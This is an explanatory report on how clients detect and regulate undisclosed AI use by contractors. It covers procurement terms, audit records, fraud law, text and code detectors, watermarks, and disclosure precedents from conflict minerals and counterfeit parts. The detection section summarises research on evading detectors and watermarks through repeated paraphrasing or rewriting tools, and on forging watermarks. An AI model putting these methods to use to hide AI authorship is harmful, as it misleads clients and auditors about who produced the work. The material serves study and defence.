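Britain's central government mostly relies on questions to bidders. Its Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, gives departments sample questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether the service will use AI. Departments decide whether to ask them, and the answer about the tender doesn't affect the score.

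Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses, including some for sellers who use AI to provide a service, but a buyer can enforce a clause only if it is in the contract. These clauses existed before the Deloitte refund in October 2025. The following month, the government's AI plan for the public service promised clearer expectations for consultants and contractors.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that help departments make decisions about people and businesses, so it wouldn't normally apply to a consultant who uses an AI model to draft a staffing plan. Newfoundland and Labrador's new declaration for bidders comes closer to covering that case.

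A declaration made with a bid may not cover AI used later in the work, as the timing row of the model clause shows. A bidder acting in good faith might not foresee a late use of AI like the one on Deloitte's citations in Australia. The embankment consultancy had not yet chosen its subcontractors when it bid.

### Terms between private firms

Large companies send their law firms written terms called outside counsel guidelines. Some now require the client's consent before a lawyer uses generative AI on a matter, or limit what the firm may charge for work done with it. American lawyers also have professional duties that apply even without these terms. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises them to tell a client about AI use if the client asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time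 they spent, so a lawyer in the analyst's position would have billed fifteen hours instead of forty.

AI developers set terms for their users too. OpenAI's terms of use have long forbidden people to present a model's output as human-made or use it to develop competing models. An annotator who asks ChatGPT which answer is better, then sells the result to a rival laboratory as a human preference, may therefore break both rules. But normally only OpenAI can enforce them, and it has no easy way of knowing where its output went. The laboratory therefore needs to ban AI use in its contract with the data vendor, and the vendor has to pass the ban on to the staffing platform and the workers.

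### What an auditor can examine

An audit right is useful only if there is something left to inspect.

| Record | What it can show | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider's logs | Which model answered, and when | The provider may delete them within weeks |
| Session transcripts | The prompts, the replies and what the user asked for | The user can delete them or hand over only some |
| Edit history | Eleven pages arriving in a single paste | People also paste text they wrote elsewhere |
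| Time records | Hours claimed for each task | People often fill them in from memory |
| Invoices | An AI subscription, or a price that doesn't fit the hours | A subscription doesn't show which job it was for |

These records are more persuasive together. Suppose the analyst's timesheet shows six hours of drafting on 18 March, but the file's history shows 4,800 words appearing at 14:02, followed by fifty minutes of small corrections. The analyst's expenses also include a chatbot subscription. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a draft typed in another program, but the auditor has good reason to ask for the chatbot transcript from that afternoon.

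Records of AI use may no longer exist by the time of an audit. OpenAI has by default kept logs of business customers' traffic for up to 30 days, and Claude Code has by default deleted the session transcripts on a user's computer after about the same time. If a subcontracted analyst used a model in March and the consultancy delivered the report in September, both kinds of record would have disappeared by the end of April. The auditor also usually can't get records directly from the provider, because the account belongs to the analyst.

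Data protection terms can make tracing harder. GSA's March draft told contractors to delete all government data, which it defined to include prompts, outputs and logs, at the end of the contract unless the government directed otherwise. It required them to preserve logs for 90 days after a security incident, but a wrong soil class doesn't count as one. The June draft kept the deletion rule, and Letson and colleagues note that it also called for audit logs that didn't capture the data itself. An auditor could learn from such a log that someone used a model on 18 March, but not what the model did. A client that wants both secrecy and a later audit has to require the contractor to keep a sealed copy.

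The council may lack the contractual right to see records that exist. Even with a full right to inspect the consultancy's files, it will find only the specialist firm's PDF and perhaps an invoice for the ground investigation. It needs a second audit right to see the specialist firm's files, where the analyst's name first appears, and a third to see the conversation with the model. A court can order outsiders to produce documents, but usually only once someone has started a lawsuit.

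American federal agencies have broader audit rights, designed mainly for checking costs. Where the price depends on hours worked or costs incurred, the standard audit clause has long let them examine a contractor's records for three years after the final payment. Under a fixed-price contract, where the contractor benefits from any time it saves, the agency often has no such right.

### The Venergy case

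A ruling in August 2026 shows that a tribunal can do a lot even when an investigation establishes little about the AI tool. Venergy, a construction management company, was in a dispute with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) over a contract the department had terminated. Venergy claimed about $4.23 million for delays, and the VA claimed about $1.84 million from Venergy for missing the deadline.

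Venergy had to hand over its audited financial statements as evidence, but the VA's expert couldn't reconcile them with information the department already had. *Discovery Fraud Comes at a Price* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) reports that someone had covered whole pages with electronic white boxes and changed figures and commentary throughout. If nobody had noticed, the changes would have raised one part of the claim by more than $1.1 million and another by more than $100,000.

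Venergy's chief executive and outside accountant both testified that they hadn't altered anything. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026), the chief executive mentioned a former employee who was keen on Grok, an AI model, and could use the chief executive's Adobe account. The chief executive didn't know whether the former employee had changed the documents, and Venergy had never contacted that person to find out.

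The evidence for AI in this case is therefore weak. Placing a white box over a page doesn't require a language model. Someone could have used a model to rewrite figures and commentary so that they matched, but nobody has shown that this happened. Access to the chief executive's account also made the question harder to answer, since its activity log might have recorded the wrong person's name.

The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between contractors and civilian agencies, found that someone at Venergy had deliberately altered the statements. It didn't need to know who had done so to dismiss the $4.23 million claim, and it called the firm's lack of interest in the matter "somewhat shocking". Venergy had produced clean copies in February, but the board held that this didn't undo the earlier misconduct. It let the firm's challenge to the termination continue, along with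 the VA's own claim, because the altered pages had no bearing on them.

A client's contract can require a supplier to investigate any credible report it receives of hidden AI use, and can make failing to investigate a breach in itself.

### Refunds, termination and exclusion

Without an agreed remedy, a client who discovers undisclosed AI use may recover very little. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and if the AI classified all sixty boreholes correctly, the council may have lost only the cost of checking. The model clause therefore requires the supplier to recheck the work and, if it hid the AI use, to refund the fee for that part. A harsher term might fail, because English courts won't enforce a payment out of all proportion to the interest it protects. For example, they might refuse to enforce a full refund for a 200-page report because of one undeclared paragraph.

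Termination is often impractical too, because by the time anyone discovers the AI use, the council has usually paid for the report and needs it. Ending the contract hurts the supplier most in long projects with work still to come.

Exclusion from future contracts is more frightening for a large consultancy than for a freelancer two contracts down the chain who has never bid for public work. American agencies can debar a firm, generally for up to three years, and Britain's Procurement Act 2023 created a central debarment list. Officials in both systems consider whether the firm is still untrustworthy, so a supplier that investigates, retrains its staff and cooperates has a fair chance of staying eligible.

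The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the penalty. In the earlier pricing example, the embankment analyst gains £1,500 by hiding the use of the model. If an audit has a 5% chance of revealing this, the penalty would have to exceed £30,000 to outweigh the gain, more than twelve times the £2,400 fee. If the chance is 25%, the penalty would only have to exceed £6,000. A client will usually do better by checking one delivery in four than by writing a harsh penalty clause that it never uses.

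### False Claims Act liability

The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. It also covers anyone who causes another person to submit one, so a subcontractor who has no contract with the government can be liable.

"Knowingly" includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government needn't prove a specific intent to defraud, but an honest mistake isn't enough. The Supreme Court held in *SuperValu* (2023) that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed at the time. Suppose the three embankment suppliers were working on a federal contract and the consultancy certified that nobody had used AI. If it had asked everyone and the analyst had lied, the consultancy would have a good defence. If its managers had avoided asking because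 they expected an awkward answer, that could be deliberate ignorance. The duty to ask in the model clause therefore protects the supplier as well as the client.

The false statement must also be material, meaning that it tends to influence whether the government pays. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding standard. Labelling a requirement a condition of payment is evidence of materiality but doesn't prove it. If an agency knows of a breach and pays anyway, that is very strong evidence that the breach wasn't material.

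This makes undisclosed AI use alone a weak basis for a case. Contractors often have no duty to disclose it, according to National Law Review, and GSA's final clause generally does not cover internal use. Some agencies want contractors to use AI. Timm describes a 2026 contract in which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration defended paying a 15% premium partly by citing the winner's plan to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. A contractor could reasonably argue that AI use would not have stopped such an agency from paying.

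False statements about human work carry more legal risk. If a firm certifies that an engineer checked all sixty boreholes when the analyst checked twenty, the agency can argue that it paid for the checking. False hours are a simpler case. If the analyst worked fifteen hours at $60 and billed forty, the government overpaid $1,500. Triple damages would be $4,500, but at 2025 rates the penalty for a single false claim was between about $14,000 and $28,600. The government doesn't need an AI disclosure rule to bring this claim, because the invoice is false whatever tool saved the time.

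For smaller cases, agencies can use the Administrative False Claims Act to pursue a contractor without a full lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The CBCA Updates Rules to Reflect New Jurisdiction over AFCA Referrals* (2026) explains that if the government has already paid a false claim, damages are double the claim's amount. The contractor has 30 days to ask for a hearing before the board that ruled on Venergy.

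Someone still has to discover the falsehood. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said after the Venergy ruling that detecting AI-driven fraud depends on whistleblowers or on something so bad that a person notices it, according to Washington Technology. The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf, and they usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. That may tempt an employee at a large consultancy who has spent months watching colleagues invent hours to come forward. But a freelancer working alone has no colleagues to report the fraud, and a lawyer is unlikely to take a case over $4,500 in damages.

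## Detecting AI in delivered text and code

A client without a whistleblower or session logs can still run a detector on the delivered file. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that three commercial detectors cost an average of two to six cents per passage, far less than an audit. How far the client can trust the result depends on the length of the text, the kind of writing and how much people changed it before delivery.

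### How detectors work

Many commercial detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell them apart. To reduce false accusations, Emi and Spero (2024), of the detector company Pangram Labs, find human texts that the network wrongly flags, have a language model write similar ones, and train the network again on both. A classifier needs training examples of the kind of work it will be used to check. If a supplier writes in a genre missing from the training data, or uses a model with an unfamiliar style, the detector may be less accurate without any sign of this in its score.

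Other detectors measure how predictable the text is. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and mostly picks likely ones, while people choose unlikely words more often. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model gives the words of a passage a high probability. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three detectors in June 2026, GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies across the text. Some detectors of this type need no training examples, but Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, and the council doesn't know which model the analyst used.

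A watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI provider builds into its model's output. In a well-known scheme for text, before choosing each word, the software uses the previous word and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists and count the green words.

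Suppose half the vocabulary is green for each word. A person writing 200 words would use 100 green ones, give or take 7. The probability of a person using at least 140 by chance is below one in ten million. A 20-word sentence with the same proportion would have 14 green words, and a person would use at least that many about 6% of the time.

Sadasivan and colleagues report that this scheme caught 99.8% of AI text in one test while wrongly flagging 1% of human news articles. But it detects only text from providers that use it. If the analyst used another company's model, or ran an open one on a laptop, about half the words would be green, just as in human writing. Each provider would also have its own secret rule, so the council would have to check the text with every provider. Unlike a C2PA manifest, a watermark is part of the wording, so it survives when someone pastes the text into a new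 template.

Code is harder to watermark than text, because one wrong character can break a program. Most methods also need access to the model's internal probabilities, which customers of commercial services don't have. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) avoids the need for this access by putting instructions in the prompt. A secret key selects a set of letters, and the prompt tells the model to start variable names and comments with them. The detector then counts initial letters. On short programming exercises, it separated marked from unmarked code well, and about 90% of the programs still worked.

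Since this method needs only a prompt, a firm could add it to its own coding assistant without the provider's help. Code that staff produced with a different assistant would carry no mark, and a client that renamed variables to match its own conventions would weaken the mark in the code it received.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on the AUROC of any detector, however it works. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing achieves 0.5, and a perfect detector achieves 1.

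Total variation distance, or TV, measures how different AI and human writing are. Take any property a text might have, such as containing no spelling mistakes, and compare how often AI texts and human texts have it. TV is the largest difference that any property could give. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

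With TV = 0.2, this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rate the human text as more likely to be AI-written in about a third of human–AI pairs.

Being flagged by a detector is a property of a text, so the share of AI texts a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text. If TV is 0.2 and a client will accept false accusations against 1% of human authors, the client can catch at most 21% of AI texts.

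The formula is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on TV shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with artificial data and with the GPT-2 models, whose larger versions came closer to human text. Recent measurements suggest otherwise for ordinary use. Epoch AI gave short, plain prompts to three leading models of mid-2026, and each of the three detectors it tested missed at most 1% of the outputs. That would be impossible if TV were near 0.2.

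*Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a contest to detect AI-generated code, offers a possible explanation. It found that the output of "base" models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, was often harder to detect. It suggests that instruction training may give models a more uniform style. A model can therefore become both more capable and easier to recognise, at least if nobody asks it to write differently.

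### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit looks much less severe if the detector can examine several samples from the same source, because any difference between human and AI writing, however small, adds up across samples. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text, so halving TV means collecting about four times as many. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

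Suppose a weak test flags 60% of AI passages and 40% of human ones. On a single passage, it is wrong 40% of the time. On 100 passages, it would flag about 60 from a supplier that always uses AI and about 40 from one that never does. A client that used 50 flags as the cutoff would misjudge either supplier only about 2% of the time.

The original limit matters most for a short section of a report. The four conclusions that the consultancy copied might come to only 150 words, and the council can't get more text by the same author. But if the specialist firm has bought forty soil sections from the analyst, it can test them together. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) recommends the same approach for social media, where combining an author's posts makes detection easier.

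The calculation for 100 passages assumes that they are independent and that the supplier uses AI either always or never. Forty soil sections written from one template repeat many of the same phrases, so they provide less evidence than forty unrelated texts. Chakraborty and colleagues show that more samples are needed when they are related. In the example, a supplier that used AI for half its work would get about 50 flags. The client would learn something about the supplier from that count, but not which passages to question.

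### Error rates on text

Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and on matching passages by four AI models. For their main tables, they set each detector's threshold, the score above which it classifies a passage as AI-written, to whatever worked best on those same passages. A client can't do that, because it doesn't know in advance which passages AI wrote. The table below therefore uses their results at a fixed threshold of 0.5, alongside Epoch AI's tests of the detectors' own classifications.

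| Test | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, mixed genres | Pangram | 0% | 1–3%, depending on the model |
| Jabarian and Imas, mixed genres | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% |
| Jabarian and Imas, mixed genres | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% |
| Epoch AI, plain prompts | All three | 0–4% | 0–1% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | All three | 0–4% | 10–18% |
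| Epoch AI, imitating a scientist | All three | 0–1% | 24–29% |

Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 at the fixed threshold, but no more than about 4% in any genre at the tuned thresholds. Jabarian and Imas recommend that a client decide what share of false accusations it can tolerate, then adjust the threshold to stay below that.

The comparison also included an older open-source detector, which flagged 95% of the human passages as AI at the fixed threshold. A client that picks a free tool on the assumption that AI detectors now work could wrongly accuse nearly everyone who submits human-written text.

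For the imitation tests, Epoch AI showed each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Many consultants do something similar, without meaning to hide anything, when they give a model last year's report and ask it to follow the format. Scientific writing is the genre closest to an engineering report, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the true miss rate is quite uncertain with such a small sample.

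Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but their actual false positive rates could still be about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because the passages came from only 99 authors. Those authors were well-known bloggers, short-story writers and scientists, who may not write much like a freelance analyst working in a second language.

Some earlier detectors often mistook non-native speakers' writing for AI output. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as AI. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose common words, which makes their writing more predictable and lowers its perplexity. Newer classifiers may have largely fixed this, but low error rates on novels and news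 articles don't prove it. A client with suppliers in several countries should test a detector on the suppliers' older work before relying on it.

AI-generated text can also be hard to detect in short passages. Jabarian and Imas found that on texts of under 50 words, GPTZero missed between 10% and 44% of Claude Opus 4's output, depending on the genre. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these texts.

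### Error rates on code

Code detectors can seem even more accurate than text detectors until someone tests them on unfamiliar code. The detector in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* made only 601 errors on 100,000 samples similar to its training data. Contractors' code is rarely that similar, because researchers train these detectors mostly on short solutions to programming puzzles.

Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, entered the same contest and tested their detector on new programming languages and on research and production code. They report macro-F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses for both human and AI code, where 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.993 on familiar code to 0.845. The detector still caught 94% of the AI code but flagged 24% of the human code. One typical false alarm was an unusually short human-written function without comments.

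Chauhan and Nur trained their detector to handle unfamiliar code, for example by hiding variable names so that it couldn't depend on them. Detectors without such precautions did far worse in *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a larger test covering two million samples, 77 AI models and nine programming languages.

| Code in the test | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar language, familiar purpose | 0.63 |
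| New language, familiar purpose | 0.42 |
| Familiar language, new purpose | 0.20 |
| New language, new purpose | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the whole test. Code written for a new purpose hurt detection more than code in a new language, probably because coding habits differ between kinds of project. Research code, for instance, often has long explanatory comments, while puzzle solutions have few. The language still matters, and *MultiAIGCD* (2025) found a particularly large drop in performance for Go when the training data didn't include it.

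A single accuracy figure can also mislead buyers. In another part of the contest, the task was to name the model family that had written each sample, but humans had written 88.4% of the samples. Chauhan and Nur's first attempt was right 88.4% of the time because it labelled almost everything human. Even the best detector that Orel and colleagues trained for this task recognised only OpenAI's models fairly well and confused most of the others. A specialist firm looking for code from one faulty model therefore can't expect a detector to replace a missing record.

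These tests mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, so error rates for the newest coding agents could be higher or lower. A client that wants to screen a supplier's production code would need to run its own trial on code whose authorship it already knows.

### Edited and merged work

Most tests on text compare pure AI output with pure human writing, but subcontracted work is rarely either. Each edit to a draft like the embankment's soil section replaces some of the model's word choices with a person's, so the traces of AI weaken at each handover even though nobody is trying to hide them.

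AI text is also harder to detect when a document merges several authors' work. Suppose the consultancy had copied all eleven AI-drafted pages into its 200-page report, where they would make up 5.5% of the text. A detector that scored the whole document at once would probably classify it as human. The council could instead split the report into 400 passages, of which 22 came from the model. If the detector catches 40% of those after editing and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce about nine correct flags and four false ones. Those results would be useful to a patient reviewer who expected some false flags. But a council that treated any flag as proof would accuse almost every supplier of a long report, because 400 human-written passages would also produce about four flags.

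Detectors also often misjudge how much of a piece of work is AI-made. Orel and colleagues tried to separate human code, AI code and mixtures of the two. Their best detector labelled 58% of the mixtures as fully AI and only 39% correctly. A supplier whose programmer wrote the design and let a model complete the functions could lose the contract over such an error. Jabarian and Imas raise a related problem with text, since a client may want to treat text written entirely by a model differently from a non-native speaker's draft that a model rephrased.

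People who want to evade detection can exploit the same weakness. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated automatic rewriting cut the detection rate for watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7%, usually with only a slight loss of quality. When Jabarian and Imas used a commercial tool to make AI text look human, GPTZero missed about half or more of the passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. The makers of detectors and rewriting tools will keep adapting to each other's products, so any published error rate needs a date.

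Watermarks can also be forged. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an outsider could learn enough about a watermark to make human writing appear to carry it. A detected watermark is therefore weak evidence that a supplier used AI if a rival had a chance to alter the file.

### One thousand deliverables

As an illustration, suppose a large client receives 1,000 deliverables in a year, 300 of them AI-written. A detector with a 1% false positive rate catches only 40% of the AI-written ones because contractors later in the chain have edited them.

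| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Human-written | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Total | 127 | 873 | 1,000 |

A flag is fairly informative here, since 120 of the 127 flagged deliverables are AI-written. A pass is much less informative, because 180 of the 873 deliverables that pass, or about 21%, are also AI-written. That is somewhat lower than the 30% the client would have estimated before running the detector, but far too high for the client to label those files "no AI".

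Flags are less reliable when AI use is rare or the detector is poorly suited to the material. If only 30 of the 1,000 deliverables were AI-written, the detector would find 12 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so nearly half its flags would be wrong. If 300 were AI-written and the detector had the 24% false positive rate that Chauhan and Nur measured on unfamiliar code, it would wrongly flag 168 human-written deliverables, more than it flagged correctly.

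A client can sensibly use a flag to decide which suppliers to ask for drafts and logs. Seven innocent suppliers would then spend an afternoon finding their files. If the client instead withheld payment because of the flag alone, those suppliers would lose their fees, and any supplier that had kept no drafts could not easily prove its innocence.

### Estimating the share of AI work

The client in this example can't identify the 180 AI-written deliverables that passed, but it can estimate that they exist. If it knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the share of flagged files with the formula

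true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate).

This gives (0.127 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01) = 0.30, the correct answer, from a detector that missed most of the AI work.

Daniotti et al. (2026, *Science*) used this approach to estimate how much code AI writes. They trained a classifier on Python functions, which are small self-contained pieces of a program. The human examples were mainly code from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To create the AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96. They then ran it on 5 million functions by 160,097 developers in six countries.

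By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions by American developers, 23–24% in France and Germany, and 20% in India. These estimates come from analyzing the code itself, so they can include AI use that a search for commit labels would miss. They cover only open-source Python projects, and the American share is probably much higher now.

An AUROC of 0.96 is good, but a classifier with that score would still lead to many unfair accusations against individual programmers. Suppose, again for illustration, that it catches 90% of AI functions and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. Out of 1,000 functions with a true AI share of 29%, it would flag 261 AI functions and 71 human ones. More than a fifth of the flags would be wrong, yet the formula would recover the exact 29% share from the total of 332. Over millions of functions, random errors in the count nearly cancel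 out. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, notes that its estimates for whole countries are more precise than those for single developers, which depend on far fewer functions.

A large sample doesn't help if the assumed error rates are wrong. If later editing had cut the detector's catch rate from 40% to 30% without the client noticing, it would flag only 97 of the 1,000 deliverables, and the formula would put the share with AI contributions at 22% instead of the true 30%. Daniotti et al. report that their classifier was somewhat less accurate on models released after their data ended, so anyone repeating the study would need to retrain or at least retest it.

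The client can check the false positive rate by running the detector on the same suppliers' reports from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Measuring the catch rate takes more work because the client would need reports that it knows were written by a model and then edited in the usual way. It might have to pay a few suppliers to make them.

Even a rough estimate could be useful in a contract dispute or a policy review. If suppliers disclose AI use in 5% of deliverables and the corrected estimate is 30%, the client knows its disclosure form isn't working, without having to accuse anyone. The client could then change the form or start auditing a random sample of deliverables.

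### What invented citations reveal

In *Lacey* and the two Deloitte reports, invented citations exposed the AI use without a detector. An invented source is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, because a person who misremembers a reference usually gets a date or page number wrong and rarely invents a book by a real professor. If the book does exist, the supplier can easily answer the accusation by producing it.

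But the check finds AI use only when nobody verified the output. If the Deloitte team had looked up every citation that the model completed, the report would have contained no false references and readers would have had no reason to suspect AI. Counting invented citations therefore measures carelessness among AI users and misses everyone who checked the model's output properly.

Carelessness matters most to many clients. A junior employee might take a day to look up all 80 references in a report, and any reference that doesn't exist is a fault in the work regardless of who wrote it. If three don't exist, the client has good reason to ask how the supplier produced the rest of the report, including the parts without references.

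## What earlier supply-chain disclosure rules achieved

Detectors and citation checks miss much AI use, so clients still rely largely on what suppliers tell them. Other industries have relied on such statements for much longer. Many American companies have to report where the metals in their products came from, and defence contractors have to trace the electronic parts they buy. Software makers, medical journals and translation agencies have their own rules about disclosing who or what contributed to a piece of work.

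### Conflict minerals and the smelter

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have long taken money from local mines, for example by taxing miners. In 2010 Congress tried to reduce this income with section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, then required the companies it oversees to report each year on any tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold that their products need. A company must ask where the metal came from. If it may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, the company must investigate further and report what it found.

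A phone maker buys tin indirectly, in circuit boards from a firm that bought its solder from another firm. The SEC's rule may not apply to either supplier, so the phone maker can only ask where the tin came from. The US Government Accountability Office's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) estimates that 95% of the companies that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, nearly all with the same standard form. Each supplier asks its own suppliers and sends back the names of the smelters, the plants that turn ore into metal.

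Smelters are a good place to check because there are far fewer of them than mines and dealers upstream or manufacturers downstream. An auditor can visit a smelter, examine where it buys its ore and publish its name if it meets the standard. The phone maker then compares the names on its suppliers' forms with the published list, and doesn't need to identify anyone further back. About 79% of companies used this kind of audit data.

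The survey is the weaker half of the system. A company may deal with about 1,000 suppliers, and 42% of the companies that ran a survey said some suppliers hadn't replied. Some distributors refused to answer because they hadn't made the product. Others sent information about everything they sold, not just what the customer had bought. The embankment consultancy would have the same problem if it asked the specialist firm about AI use in the soil section and received a list of every AI tool the firm's staff had ever used.

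Of the companies that investigated further in 2023, 62% still couldn't determine whether their minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours. GAO had earlier put the share at 67% for the 2015 filings (GAO 2016), 44% in 2020, and 53% for the 2022 filings (*Conflict Minerals*). Each figure could be off by about ten percentage points, so the dip in 2020 may be partly real, but eight years of practice produced no lasting improvement. Only 15% of the companies that investigated in 2023 could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not.

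Smelter audits have gaps too. Some smelters have left the audit programmes, arguing that the SEC's rule doesn't cover many of their direct customers. Smelters also regard their sources as trade secrets, so some programmes publish only a combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. Before the ore reaches a smelter, workers at approved mines put it in tagged bags, but smugglers have used genuine tags to sell ore from other mines. Signed statements have the same weakness, because a signature can be valid even when the statement is false.

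Under SEC staff guidance from 2014, a company needs an independent audit of its investigation only if it labels a product "DRC conflict free". This gives companies a reason to avoid the label. None of the 100 companies in GAO's 2023 sample used it, and only seven of all 1,017 filers submitted an audit. If a client likewise audited only those suppliers who claimed "no AI", most of them would probably stop making the claim.

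Some companies also read a 2017 staff statement as a sign that the SEC wouldn't enforce the rule. Companies still had to file by June 2026, though Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) notes that relief from enforcement of some investigation duties remained in effect. Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access to mineral* (2026) reports that two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee asked the president in June to end, narrow or waive the rule. They cited an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on it.

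GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC, and found that it was associated with the spread of violence around informal gold mines. The SEC disputed some of these findings. The 62% figure is more relevant to an AI disclosure rule, whose aim is easier to achieve because it is only to tell clients what they are buying. Most companies couldn't answer the question even with a standard form, a public list of audited smelters and a legal duty to try.

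### Counterfeit parts in military aircraft

A counterfeit electronic part can be a fake or a used part that someone has cleaned, sanded and relabelled as new. In 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked large defence contractors and some of their testing firms how often they had found suspect parts over two years. The companies reported 1,800 cases involving about a million parts. According to Evertiq, an electronics news site, those cases involved 650 companies. The committee's staff traced about 100 cases back from buyer to seller, and more than 70% led to China.

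The table traces three of those parts. Its details come from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a November 2011 hearing.

| Equipment | Path of the part | How the military's supplier found out | When the military heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-vision unit for the SH-60B helicopter | Shenzhen dealer, British distributor, Californian dealer, Massachusetts company, recycler, Texan subcontractor, Raytheon | The committee told Raytheon | September 2011 |
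| Display unit for the C-27J transport plane | Shenzhen dealer, Californian distributor, L-3 Display Systems, Alenia, L-3 Integrated Systems | A part failed on an aircraft in November 2010 | September 2011 |
| Ice detector for the P-8A patrol plane | Shenzhen dealer, Florida dealer, Californian test laboratory, BAE, Boeing | A part fell out of its socket in December 2009 | August 2011 |

The Massachusetts company sent the helicopter's transistors to the recycler as scrap, among 72 pounds of surplus stock. They seemed to be in their original packaging, so the recycler sold them as new. The most important fact about them, that they had been scrapped, was lost in a single handover, and every later buyer thought they were new.

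In the other two cases, a contractor knew about the problem and didn't tell the military for months. BAE warned Boeing in January 2010 that the ice-detector parts were unacceptable, and Boeing told the Navy 19 months later, after the committee had asked about them. L-3 had bought more than 28,000 parts from the same Shenzhen dealer. At least 14,000 were suspect, and at the time of the hearing L-3 hadn't identified which military systems might contain the rest. The specialist firm with 80 reports and no record of which model had produced them would be in much the same position as L-3.

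The Senate Armed Services Committee published its final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*, in May 2012. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), the committee faulted both the Department of Defense and its contractors for failing to detect counterfeit parts, test them adequately or report them.

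### Trace the part or test it

Electronic parts are easier to check than AI-written text because a laboratory can examine them. BAE's engineers found bent leads, signs of sanding and supposedly identical parts of different sizes. For GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators posing as buyers ordered 16 parts online, some with part numbers that didn't exist. An independent laboratory tested the ones with real numbers, and none of the 16 was legitimate.

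Switching a part on to see whether it works is a much weaker test. Xilinx, which made the original ice-detector parts, told the committee that a reused part could work at first and then fail without warning. Counterfeiters also learn what the laboratories look for. Raytheon's Vivek Kamath told the committee that by the time his company had worked out a test, "they have figured out how to get around it". Makers of AI detectors have the same problem, because people use rewriting tools to evade detection.

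Congress responded before the final report was out. According to ERAI, an industry body that tracks counterfeit parts, section 818 of the defence act for 2012 required contractors and subcontractors at every tier to buy from trusted suppliers whenever possible, and to report suspect parts to the authorities and to a database shared between government and industry. It also made deliberate trafficking in counterfeit military goods a crime.

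Under the defence department's later contract clauses, a contractor that isn't an electronic part's manufacturer or an authorised dealer must be able to trace the part back to the manufacturer. If it can't, it must inspect and test the part itself. The contractor must also put the same terms in its subcontracts for electronic parts.

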